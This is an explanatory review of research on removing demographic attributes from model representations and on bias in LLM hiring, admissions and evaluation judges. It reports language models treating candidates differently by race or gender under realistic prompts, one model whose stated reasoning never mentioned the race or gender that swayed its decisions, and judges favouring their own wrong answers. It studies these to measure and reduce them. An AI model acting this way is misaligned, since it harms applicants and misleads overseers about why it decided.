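A second limit applies even to linear readers. A study by He and colleagues examined embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays, which a hospital might share so that others could learn to detect a collapsed lung. The hospital would want to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

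A linear score that is 1 for every collapsed lung and 0 for every healthy one would average 0.88 for patients with tubes and 0.11 for the others. Erasing the tube feature makes these averages equal. If the score still separates sick from healthy patients by one point in both groups, it has to be 0.77 lower for a patient with a tube than for a patient with the same diagnosis and no tube. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then detect the tube from the lower score. He et al. prove more generally that if the hidden attribute is associated with the outcome, and a linear score still predicts the outcome after erasure, the attribute must remain detectable among people with the same outcome.

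The experiment agreed with the theory. After erasure, the AUC of a linear detector for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. Attackers who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, though their AUC fell from 0.870 to 0.771. A common audit missed this because attackers without the diagnosis reached only 0.804. The diagnosis alone gives 0.886, so the embeddings appeared to disclose nothing extra.

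The same arithmetic applies to an overseer that scores job candidates. If the women in a pool are better qualified on average, erasing gender means that a linear score that still tracks qualifications must treat women unfairly, either by marking them down relative to equally qualified men or by giving less credit for their qualifications.

He and colleagues propose erasing the attribute separately within each diagnosis. This restored the linear detector's AUC to 0.865 and left about as much leakage within each diagnosis as before (0.767). But the method requires correct outcome labels, which a designer with biased labels doesn't have.

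### Erasure against every reader

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, it is intractable to erase a feature so that no nonlinear reader can recover it while preserving other information. In the worst case, the activations could contain the feature in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find it.

Researchers have nevertheless made progress on ordinary data. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that even the best earlier methods left attackers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance at guessing gender or race. Their method, Obliviator, brought the attackers close to chance by training a series of encoders to reduce a statistical measure that is zero only when the representation and the feature are independent. A stronger attacker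 than the ones they trained might still do better.

Because Obliviator works gradually, Akbari and colleagues could track how much useful information it destroyed. The loss depended on the model. Predictions of profession from BERT's activations became noticeably less accurate as the erasure of gender neared completion, but accuracy fell only mildly with activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and access to the profession labels. Obliviator also destroyed more useful information when the data tied the feature closely to the outcome, for example when 80% of the happy posts and only 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English.

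Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to compress the activations and a decoder to reconstruct them from the compressed version and the true value of the feature. The encoder doesn't need to store the feature because the decoder receives it separately, and a penalty discourages any dependence between the compressed version and the feature. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the compressed version is fully independent of the feature, the compressed version keeps everything except the feature, and no reader of any kind can recover the feature from it. In their tests, the method preserved more useful information than Obliviator at the same level of leakage.

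Ordinary training only approximates those two conditions. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the feature. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when it isn't, no method can erase the feature completely and keep everything useful. For example, a candidate's career history is useful to an employer but also contains information about the candidate's gender, so an eraser has to damage the history or leave some of that information in.

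### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

All of these tests measure whether someone can recover the feature. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, measured decisions instead. They had language models decide whether to interview applicants for IT jobs. They took 111 real resumes and added names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white, male or female candidate. They calculated bias as the difference in interview rates between groups with otherwise identical resumes.

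Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement of principles. These seemed to be enough in simple prompts, where four open-weight models had racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, even though the prompts still contained the same instructions. Mistral Small 24B's gap, for example, rose from 2 points to 11.

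The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity statements on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but similar gaps remained after they deleted the statements.

The commercial models were just as hard to predict. With Meta's text in the prompt and only a yes or no allowed, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers had commercial models explain their reasoning first, but it came back when the prompt also demanded high selectivity. In a separate test, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 resumes when only the candidate's name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

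Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymised resumes. They removed the demographic signals and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Because a college may also suggest prestige or a region, they chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Deleting the names had not prevented the bias, and an employer may have good reasons to keep the college on the resume.

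To remove the bias, they edited the activations. They ran each open-weight model on a separate set of artificial scenarios and averaged its activations at each layer for each group. Let $u$ be the direction from one group's average to the other's, after some rescaling, with length 1. Let $b$ be the midpoint between the two averages along that direction. The edit replaces each activation $v$ with

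$$v' = v - (u \cdot v - b)\,u$$

Here $u \cdot v$ is the activation's position along the direction that separates, say, Black from white candidates. The edit sets this position to the midpoint $b$ for every activation and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. The researchers applied it for both race and gender, at every layer and every word. They had first tried setting the position to zero, but this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

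After the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on the college test, even though the researchers had derived the directions from texts that signalled race in other ways. This is good evidence that the models had been responding at least partly to race. It also shows an advantage over redaction, because nobody had to identify the college as a proxy.

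The table shows two possible drawbacks: the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the change in the share of candidates accepted with the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
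| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

With the simple prompts, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the table mainly to correcting bias. That is hard to believe for Gemma-3 12B, whose rate rose by 13.5 points. Raising the acceptance rate of the less favoured half of candidates by even 12 points would raise the overall rate by only 6, so the edit probably made this model more lenient in general.

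The study covered only two races and two genders, its prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, and it did not test whether the edited models chose better candidates. LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover the edit, because the researchers fitted it to one kind of text and used it on another, and the groups' averages may still differ in other directions. An employer using a commercial model through its public interface generally can't apply the edit, which requires access to the model's activations.

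### Full independence means equal selection rates

Suppose an eraser succeeded completely, so that a representation $R$ contained no information about $A$. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, point out that any decision based only on $R$ would then be independent of $A$ too. If a university admits an applicant when $d(R) = 1$, then

$$P\big(A=a \mid d(R)=1\big) = P(A=a)$$

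Under every possible admissions rule, the share of women among those admitted must equal their share among the applicants, apart from chance.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for 50 places, and 30 of the women and 20 of the men meet the standard. A university that could identify these 50 qualified applicants would admit exactly them. If it instead used a representation of applicants that was fully independent of sex, it would on average admit 25 women and 25 men. At least five qualified women would lose their places to men who do not meet the standard.

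Isley and colleagues reject erasure for this reason, and warn that American courts might treat it as illegal gender or racial balancing. Akbari and colleagues agree with them on the mathematics, but count movement towards equal rates as an improvement in fairness. Someone who believes that earlier discrimination caused the difference in qualifications may well prefer equal rates, while someone who trusts the standard will not.

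Linear erasure only equalises the average of a linear score across groups, not necessarily the selection rates. For instance, if women's scores vary more than men's, a larger share of women than men may pass a high cut-off even though the averages are equal.

### Injecting a bias of known size

Redaction, marginalisation and erasure all start with the whole file and try to remove the influence of one feature. Isley and colleagues suggest admitting only the criteria that should count. To compare the approaches, they needed labels with a known amount of bias, but the amount in real labels is unknown because nobody observes true quality.

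The researchers used 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy from the 2025–26 admissions round. Each contained a resume, transcripts, short essays and three letters of recommendation. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth and then corrupted them. They added a random amount averaging $b$ points to each man's score and subtracted a similar amount from each woman's, with $b$ ranging from 0 to 2.5. At $b = 2.5$, the labels favoured men by an average of 5 points over women with the same original score.

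They then trained a model to predict the corrupted scores from text embeddings, which summarised each application in about 1,000 numbers. Gender was not an input, but a separate model could predict an applicant's gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.996.

To measure the bias that the scoring model had inherited, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application by changing the name, pronouns, titles, family terms and memberships such as fraternities. The bias is the average difference between the two versions' predicted scores. Let $\pi$ be the probability that an applicant is a man, given the embedding. Isley and colleagues prove that, for a model that predicts as well as possible,

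$$\text{bias} = \text{baseline} + 2b \times E\big[\pi(\text{male version}) - \pi(\text{female version})\big]$$

The baseline is the bias the model would have had with the uncorrupted scores. The rest is the injected bias multiplied by how strongly the representation signals gender. This formula follows because the best blind predictor averages the labels of men and women, weighted by the probability of each gender. The formula assumes that the injected bias depends only on gender.

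In these data, the signal was 0.912, so the model inherited about 91% of the injected bias. The baseline was −0.67, a slight preference for women. With $b = 2.5$, the formula gives $-0.67 + 5 \times 0.912 = 3.89$ points in men's favour. Isley and colleagues found that the measured bias matched the formula's predictions almost perfectly. At this level of bias, admitting the top 20% by predicted score would have reduced the share of women to effectively zero, and the class would have been worse by the officers' original scores.

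The baseline is strange, because it appeared with uncorrupted labels and seems not to reflect any bias in the officers' decisions. A model with a broader set of inputs had virtually no such bias. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed something relevant to admission that was more common among women, and that female pronouns and names then served as proxies for it. For a linear model, they show that the bias is

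$$\text{bias} = s \cdot \alpha$$

where $s$ is the average change in the representation when the applicant's gender is switched and $\alpha$ is the model's list of weights. The weights may be nonzero because the labels are biased or because a useful input is missing, and the two causes can look the same from outside. The researchers apply this to a well-known case in which Amazon's experimental hiring model penalised resumes containing the word "women's". Most people blamed biased hiring records. Isley and colleagues point out that the model might instead have lacked information about the job that correlated with gender. If so, cleaning the labels would not have fixed it.

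### Scoring only what should count

The researchers worked with the programme's admissions staff to draw up 396 criteria: 335 on academic performance, including grades in particular courses, 39 on the letters, 14 on the essays and 8 on the applicant's work history. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series then read each application and filled in a value for each criterion. The final model received only these values, which Isley and colleagues call a rubric embedding, and learned from the corrupted scores how much weight to give each one.

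They compared it with two familiar remedies. For redaction, they replaced names and gendered words with neutral ones before computing the text embeddings. For marginalisation, they averaged the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. The table shows the results as they increased the bias in the labels.

| Inputs to the model | Effect of switching gender | Women admitted | Quality of the class |
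|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | Up to about 3.9 points in men's favour | Fell to almost none | Fell |
| Redacted text embeddings | None, by construction | Fewer than with the rubric | Lower than with the rubric |
| Marginalised text embeddings | None, by construction | Substantially fewer than with the rubric | Lower than with the rubric, but generally better than redaction |
| 396 rubric items | Almost none | Closest to balance | Highest |

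Redaction passed the switching test perfectly but did not prevent the bias. The test changes only explicit mentions of gender, such as names and pronouns, which the redaction software had already removed, so an auditor who relied on it would have approved the redaction. A model could still predict gender from the redacted embeddings with an AUC of 0.812, and the scoring model could match the corrupted scores better by using the same clues.

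Marginalisation failed for a different reason. Before the researchers added any bias, the model based on text embeddings slightly favoured applications that seemed to be from women, probably to make up for information the embeddings lacked. Averaging the two versions cancelled this preference along with the injected bias, so women lost credit they seem to have deserved.

A model given both the text embeddings and the rubric items also did worse than one given only the rubric items. Adding the approved criteria was not enough, and the researchers had to remove the embeddings.

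These results probably overstate somewhat how well the rubric works. The researchers measured quality by the officers' own scores, and they had built the rubric by studying what those officers look for. The rubric also selected the classes with the best grades and standardised test scores, which is reassuring, though grades are among its criteria. The comparison included no outcomes from after admission, such as how well the students later did.

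### When fewer inputs predict better

Throwing information away improved the selection, and Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) explain when this happens in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. Their main example is the risk assessment that an American judge may consult before deciding whether to detain someone. The judge cares about future crimes, but the assessment's developers have records only of arrests.

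Arrests are biased labels because the police don't patrol everywhere equally. The article cites a study of Seattle in which the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Another study estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that neighbourhoods with similar amounts of speeding still received different numbers of tickets. Past medical spending is also a biased label. Some health systems use it to estimate patients' needs, but white patients on average spend more than equally sick Black patients.

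If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to commit a crime in future. But they are more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will therefore use the neighbourhood to raise that person's risk score, when it should lower it.

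In general, let $Y$ be the true outcome, $X$ the inputs that the designer will keep and $Z$ an input that the designer might add. Write $\hat Y_X$ and $\hat Y_{X,Z}$ for the best predictions of the biased label without and with $Z$. Expanding the squares shows how much adding $Z$ changes the mean squared error in predicting the true outcome:

$$E\big[(\hat Y_{X,Z}-Y)^2\big] - E\big[(\hat Y_X-Y)^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y_{X,Z}\mid X)\big] - 2\,E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y_{X,Z},\,Y\mid X)\big]$$

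The variance term measures how far $Z$ moves the predictions, and the covariance term measures how well those movements follow the true outcome. With accurate labels the two terms are equal, so adding $Z$ can only help. With biased labels, $Z$ may move the predictions a lot without making them more accurate. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving $Z$ out is at least as good as including it whenever the covariance is zero or negative. When the prediction is linear in $Z$, this happens if, among people with the same $X$, $Z$ correlates with the biased label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

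Suppose the earlier reward model, whose labellers gave long answers a 2-point bonus, starts with only an accurate measure of quality. Adding length changes its predictions by an amount with variance 1 and zero covariance with true quality, so its mean squared error against true quality rises by 1. Adding bullet points instead raises the error by 0.64. Either addition would make the model better at predicting the labels, so a developer who checked it against held-out labels would choose the worse model.

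The same reversal occurred in the admissions study. The models with text embeddings predicted the corrupted scores more accurately than the rubric model did, but the rubric model best predicted the officers' original scores. According to Isley and colleagues, the officers' scores depended almost entirely on what the rubric captured. Once a model had the rubric, the text embeddings added little information about quality but a lot about gender.

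A designer usually can't check these conditions directly, because the covariance involves the true outcome, which nobody has recorded. The designer of a risk assessment must assume something about how neighbourhoods affect crime. A rubric also relies on the assumption that the experts have listed everything that matters.

### Where a rubric can still go wrong

Biased labels can distort the weights on approved criteria. Isley and colleagues give public service as an example. Suppose half of the applicants are women, half of the women and 30% of the men have done public service, and the labels are 2 points too low for every woman. Women then make up about 63% of the applicants with public service and 42% of those without. A model fitted to these labels will undervalue public service by $2 \times (0.625 - 0.417)$, or about 0.4 points. Men with public service lose those points too, but more women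 do. Switching the applicant's gender would not reveal the problem, because the public service stays on the form.

An approved criterion can itself be a proxy for the hidden feature. A short list of criteria reduces this problem because it gives the model fewer clues to combine. In the admissions study, the share of women admitted by the rubric model stayed stable even when the researchers injected a large bias. A different list might contain stronger clues to gender, so a designer should still check how well the criteria together predict it.

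Rubrics also take a lot of work to develop. The researchers reviewed the programme's guidelines, observed how officers evaluated applications and took part in committee discussions, then checked the language models' readings against human ones. They think only part of this work can be automated, but add that doing it can start a useful discussion about which factors should count.

A rubric that leaves out group membership also prevents its use where it would help. In medicine, a patient's group sometimes helps predict risk, and a university with an affirmative action policy may want to consider an applicant's group.

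Finally, the language model that fills in the rubric still reads the whole application. Isley and colleagues checked for explicit influence by running it on the male and female versions, and found almost no effect on the final scores. That check does not cover subtler clues, such as writing style. It is legitimate to ask the model whether an essay is clear, but its answer may still depend on a style that is more common in one group than another.

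## Whether judges use the proxies that remain

Even when a hidden feature can be recovered from the rest of the input, it may have no clear effect on an LLM judge's scores, as in Chae and colleagues' experiment on story constraints. Only experiments can show how often this happens with prompted judges.

### Separating recoverability from reliance

Researchers usually test whether a hidden feature can be recovered by using a separate classifier. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), for example, trains classifiers to predict gender and ethnicity from anonymised German resumes with gendered wording neutralised. Researchers can also ask the judge to guess the feature, which shows what it can infer on request but not whether it makes that inference while scoring a candidate.

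Researchers can measure a judge's reliance on proxies by changing only the proxies and comparing the scores. Suppose two copies of a resume list the same jobs and degrees, but one lists hobbies more common among men and the other hobbies more common among women. A difference in scores suggests that the judge relies on the hobbies, but not necessarily that it inferred anyone's gender, since a robotics club may also suggest technical skill. Any change to the text can also shift the scores, so it is useful to measure how much they shift when one typically male set of hobbies replaces another.

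Removing proxies one class at a time helps show which ones matter, but the order of removal can mislead. Suppose a candidate's languages and volunteering each reveal ethnicity. If the researcher removes volunteering first, ethnicity stays recoverable until the languages are removed too, so the languages seem to carry all the information. Removing the languages first would make volunteering seem decisive instead. Testing each class alone as well is safer.

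### Anonymised resumes in Singapore

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) applied these tests to 18 language models. They collected 100 real job descriptions from Singapore, leaving out any that required a particular language or ethnicity, and had a language model write one resume for each. Every resume had small weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, so that extra details could raise its score as well as lower it.

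The researchers then added a section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They wrote five versions of this section for each gender in each of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian). This produced 4,000 resume variants, none of which contained a name or stated the candidate's ethnicity or gender. One version for a Malay man listed crowd control at Friday prayers, and one for an Indian woman listed Bharatanatyam, a classical dance. The 100 neutral resumes did not have this section.

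The models identified the groups accurately. Tan and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of its guesses that are right, and has a maximum of 1. Averaged over the four groups, F1 for ethnicity ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 across the models tested, and F1 for gender from 0.911 to 0.980. Thirty-two human volunteers did about as well.

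For Gemini 3 Flash, ethnicity F1 stayed at about 0.97 or higher when the researchers removed hobbies, then volunteering, then activities. It fell to 0.130 when they also removed languages, close to the 0.10 that a model would get by naming the same group every time. Gender F1 depended on the other markers. It was 0.474 with languages alone and rose to 0.774, 0.861 and 0.980 as the researchers added activities, then volunteering, then hobbies.

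To measure reliance, the researchers asked each model to choose between a variant and the neutral resume for the same job, showing each pair in both orders. The model could declare a tie, which counted as half a win. If the added section made no difference, every group would win 50% of the time.

| Markers | Male-dominated jobs | Female-dominated jobs | Balanced jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 59.2% | 63.8% | 64.8% |
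| Caucasian | 58.1% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| Malay | 56.2% | 60.3% | 59.3% |
| Indian | 55.6% | 60.3% | 58.0% |

Over all 100 jobs, these figures average to about 63% for Chinese markers, 60% for Caucasian, 59% for Malay and 58% for Indian. Resumes with markers from any group beat the neutral resume. Including the section added about 10 points, twice the difference between the most and least favoured ethnic markers. But the order of the groups was fairly consistent across the models. Among the eight groups, Chinese men had an average rank of 1.32, while Indian men and women both averaged about 6.6.

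In a second test, the models scored each resume separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded how often each group reached the highest score given for a job. If the markers had made no difference, all 41 resumes would have tied, so every group would have reached the top score every time. On average, groups reached it about 30% of the time. The gap between a model's most and least favoured groups averaged 6.3 percentage points. Chinese men again ranked highest and Malay women lowest, and men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups.

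That 30% indicates how easily irrelevant details shift a score, but it exaggerates the size of the shifts, because losing a single point drops a resume out of the tie. An employer who interviews only the top scorers would also reject some applicants because an irrelevant detail lowered their score by a point.

Asking for two or three sentences of reasons before the verdict did not reduce the average gap between the most and least favoured groups, which rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the direct comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring test. Tan and colleagues suggest that explanations may amplify bias, but their evidence is weak. In the direct comparisons, the gap shrank for nine models and grew for nine, and the confidence intervals for the averages overlap a great deal. The results show only that asking for reasons does not reliably reduce bias.

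### What the resume gaps reflect

Some of the markers may be relevant to the job, so Tan and colleagues repeated the direct comparison with four models on resumes that differed from the neutral version only in the line listing languages. The Chinese version had the highest win rate with all four. The gap between the most and least favoured languages ranged from 0.8 points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5-mini, which chose the Chinese version 89% of the time.

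This rules out an effect of hobbies, but languages might also be relevant to the job. About three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, and an employer may value a candidate who speaks Mandarin even if the job description doesn't ask for it. GPT-5-mini also preferred the least favoured language line to no line about 76% of the time, so it gave considerable credit for languages in general. The test shows that a proxy for ethnicity affected the verdicts, but not whether the models were responding to ethnicity.

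The results for gender suggest that judges may often respond to the proxy itself. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that an earlier audit of 22 models in 70 professions found that nearly all of them favoured women. If Tan and colleagues' models had inferred gender from the hobbies and favoured women in the same way, women should have scored higher, but men did. A plausible reason is that building computers seems more useful to an employer than baking pastries. This comparison is only suggestive because the audits used different models and materials. If the explanation is right, a judge with no bias against women could still mark them down for interests that are more common among women.

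Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical markers. A real Malay applicant might list none of the activities in the Malay versions, and few resumes contain four strong clues to ethnicity. Tan and colleagues therefore describe the gaps as a measure of how vulnerable the models are to obvious cues, not as estimates of discrimination in actual hiring.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, varied the strength of the cues. They also questioned the conclusion that languages were what mattered, because Tan and colleagues had always removed languages last. Chen and Xiao wrote 20 strong resumes for professional jobs in Sydney, gave every candidate the same language line, and added prose suggesting an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open-weight models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time, so deleting the languages from a resume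 would not be enough to hide a candidate's background. The models were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the subtlest cues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models.

The cues hardly affected the scores. Any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the models also shortlisted every candidate, so their shortlists could not show a preference. Chen and Xiao's candidates met all the mandatory requirements, while Tan and colleagues' candidates each had some shortcoming. Extra details may matter more when a candidate is borderline, which would explain part of the difference between the studies. The studies also used different models.

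Chen and Xiao also found that the format of the question can create an apparent bias. When they forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever resume came first, and minority candidates seemed to be selected 0.39 times as often as Anglo ones. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a preregistered audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and order preferences were about as large as the demographic effects. The question format does not explain Tan and colleagues' results, since they allowed ties and tested both orders.

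### Small gaps in recent models

Other audits leave the candidate's name on the resume and test whether it affects the decision. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of resumes identical except for a typically Black or typically white name. Each model answered only yes or no on whether to call the candidate, for 24,024 pairs based on real American job postings.

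The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, usually by less than 2 points. The newest OpenAI model in the study, GPT-5.4-mini, had no significant gap on race or gender. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after pretraining. They may be right, but the study includes only one model from before 2024.

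A name is a much stronger clue to race than a hobby, and it is among the first things that redaction removes. If a model doesn't respond to race when the name signals it clearly, it is unlikely to respond when only a hobby hints at it. The small gaps are therefore reassuring, but the model might still respond to the hobby itself. This audit's prompts were also short, whereas Karvonen and Marks found their largest gaps with more realistic ones, and a college alone was enough to sway their models.

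Small average gaps can also hide many changed decisions. GPT-5.4-mini favoured Black names by an insignificant 0.14 points, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4%). The changes went about equally in each direction. Many may have nothing to do with race, because a model near the boundary between yes and no can switch its answer after any small edit. A comparison between two white names would show how often this happens.

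The direction of a bias also depends on the country and the audit method. The American audits mostly find preferences for Black and female names, while the models in Singapore favoured Chinese and Caucasian men. For India, *Can AI Judge You?* cites one study in which models shortlisted more candidates with dominant-caste names, and another that swapped names in interview transcripts and detected no effect. Employers can't rely on an audit from another country to predict how a judge will treat their own applicants.

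### Hiding who wrote an answer

Authorship is harder to test than ethnicity because the proxies appear throughout the text. Mahbub and Feng tried to hide authorship by changing the text slightly. They used multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles of around 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason, and a judge compared its own answer with another model's. They ran each comparison in both orders and discarded inconsistent verdicts.

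The researchers focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, because favouring its own answer does harm there. The correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference came from the same cases. To make the judge less likely to recognise its own answer, they had a separate model replace two words in that answer with synonyms. "Accuracy" here means how often the judge correctly chose its rival's answer.

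This small change made every judge more accurate in the harmful cases. Among four additional judges, accuracy rose from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral Small and by about 3 points for the others. Human raters considered the two versions equally good, which suggests that the synonyms didn't work by making the answers worse. The edits also affected the judges much more when the answer was their own than when it came from another model. Rewriting code in a different style, without changing what it did, had a similar effect in most comparisons.

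The gains were modest, and the four additional judges became only 1 to 3 points worse at recognising their own answers. The edits also reduced support for a judge's own answer when it was right. Across both kinds of case, six of nine judges became more accurate, but DeepSeek-V3 became 2.8 points less accurate.

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers sounded like the judge. They expected the bias to shrink further, but both self-recognition and the harmful preference increased. They attribute this to "shared belief", meaning that once the style was the same, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which was usually its own.

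Suppose a judge has read a story and concluded that the captain lied, when in fact the mate did. Later it compares two unsigned answers, one blaming the captain and the other blaming the mate. If it reads the story the same way again, it will choose the first answer, even without knowing who wrote it. The only way to hide this cue is to delete the claim that the captain lied, which is what the judge has to assess. The designer can instead use a different model as the judge, or take a majority vote among several, as Mahbub and Feng recommend. This works only to the extent that the other judges don't make the same mistake.

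Shared belief explains why matching the style did not eliminate the preference, but the reason the preference grew is less clear. A judge that considers an answer wrong might paraphrase it less convincingly, which would weaken the rival's case. Style still mattered to the stronger models in a further experiment. When the researchers attached an explanation written by the judge to the rival's correct option, the three stronger judges became more likely to choose that option, but the weaker judges did not.

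### A control for difficult questions

A judge that got a question wrong may be bad at judging any answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies mistook much of this general weakness for self-preference. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with one from another model that was also wrong, and had the judge compare it with the same rival answer. If $J$ is the judge, $R$ the rival and $K$ the other model, the remaining self-preference is

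$$\Delta = P(J \text{ prefers its own answer to } R\text{'s}) - P(J \text{ prefers } K\text{'s answer to } R\text{'s})$$

They applied this to the methods of four earlier studies, including Mahbub and Feng's. On tasks without a single right answer, they compared answers that other language models had rated worse than the rival's. The table shows some of the results.

| Task and judge | Preference for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
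|---|---|---|
| Long reading passages, Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Long reading passages, Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Long reading passages, Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | 6.5 points |
| General knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| General knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

Llama 4 Scout preferred its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, but it also preferred other models' wrong answers about 29% of the time, so only the difference can be due to authorship. The two smaller judges preferred other models' wrong answers more often than their own. Across all the tests, the preference for other models' wrong answers accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant after controlling for it.

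The remaining 10.4% was concentrated in certain judges and tasks. Larger models tended to have more of it, as earlier studies found, and it was substantial on the general knowledge test. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but that researchers have often looked for it in the wrong models.

The control matches answers by whether they are worse than the rival's, so $J$ and $K$ may be wrong in different ways. If so, part of the excess could still come from shared belief, because the judge agrees with its own mistake but not with $K$'s. To check this, the researchers repeated the comparison using only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer. The results were consistent but less precise. Agreement with the answer can't explain an excess in these cases, so style or recognition becomes a more likely cause.

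This criticism applies less to Mahbub and Feng's synonym experiment than to their estimates of self-preference. Changing two words doesn't make the question easier, so a judge's general weakness on hard questions can't explain why its verdict changed.

Quality and authorship are similarly confounded in Chae and colleagues' data. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above those of other models, the largest gap of the ten judges. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best.

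*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges favoured their own outputs more when they recognised them, especially on coding tasks. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) reports that stronger models are generally better at recognising their own text, partly because models tend to claim text they consider good. If judges claim text for this reason, recognition and preference will be correlated even though recognition does not cause the preference.

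### How much reliance the evidence supports

In all of these tests, researchers chose proxies they thought should not affect the verdict, so any change was an error. But real proxies can carry useful information. For example, a patient's neighbourhood may correlate with race and also help predict illness. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, therefore compared how much models rely on such fields with how predictive the fields are.

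The researchers gave four models pairs of simulated patients and asked which patient should have priority. Each patient had a profile of 6 to 18 numbers. Two thirds of these numbers always helped to predict the patient's risk. The rest were proxies, which shifted with a hidden group that the prompt never mentioned. The researchers controlled whether the proxies also helped to predict risk. To measure a model's reliance on the proxies, they changed one patient's proxies to the values the patient would have had in the other group and kept everything else the same. Reliance was the resulting change, in percentage points, in the probability that the model chose that patient.

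The prompt also contained 80 example patients with their risk scores. Wu and Xiao fitted a standard statistical model, a Bayesian linear regression, to these examples and measured its reliance on the proxies in the same way. With this regression as the reference, a language model's reliance is excessive if it is higher than the regression's and insufficient if it is lower.

When the proxies predicted nothing, the reference's average reliance was zero, while the language models' was 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers then made the proxies more predictive in steps, until the reference's reliance reached 23 points. The language models barely adjusted. For each point the reference's reliance rose, the reliance of Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen rose by an average of only 0.05 points. A repeated measurement of GPT-5.6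 Terra gave a higher figure, 0.28, but with a wide margin of error.

DeepSeek's reliance on the proxies was 24 points when the evidence supported none, and 21 points when it supported 23. An audit that only swapped the proxies would have measured nearly the same reliance in both cases, though it was almost entirely unjustified in the first and about right in the second.

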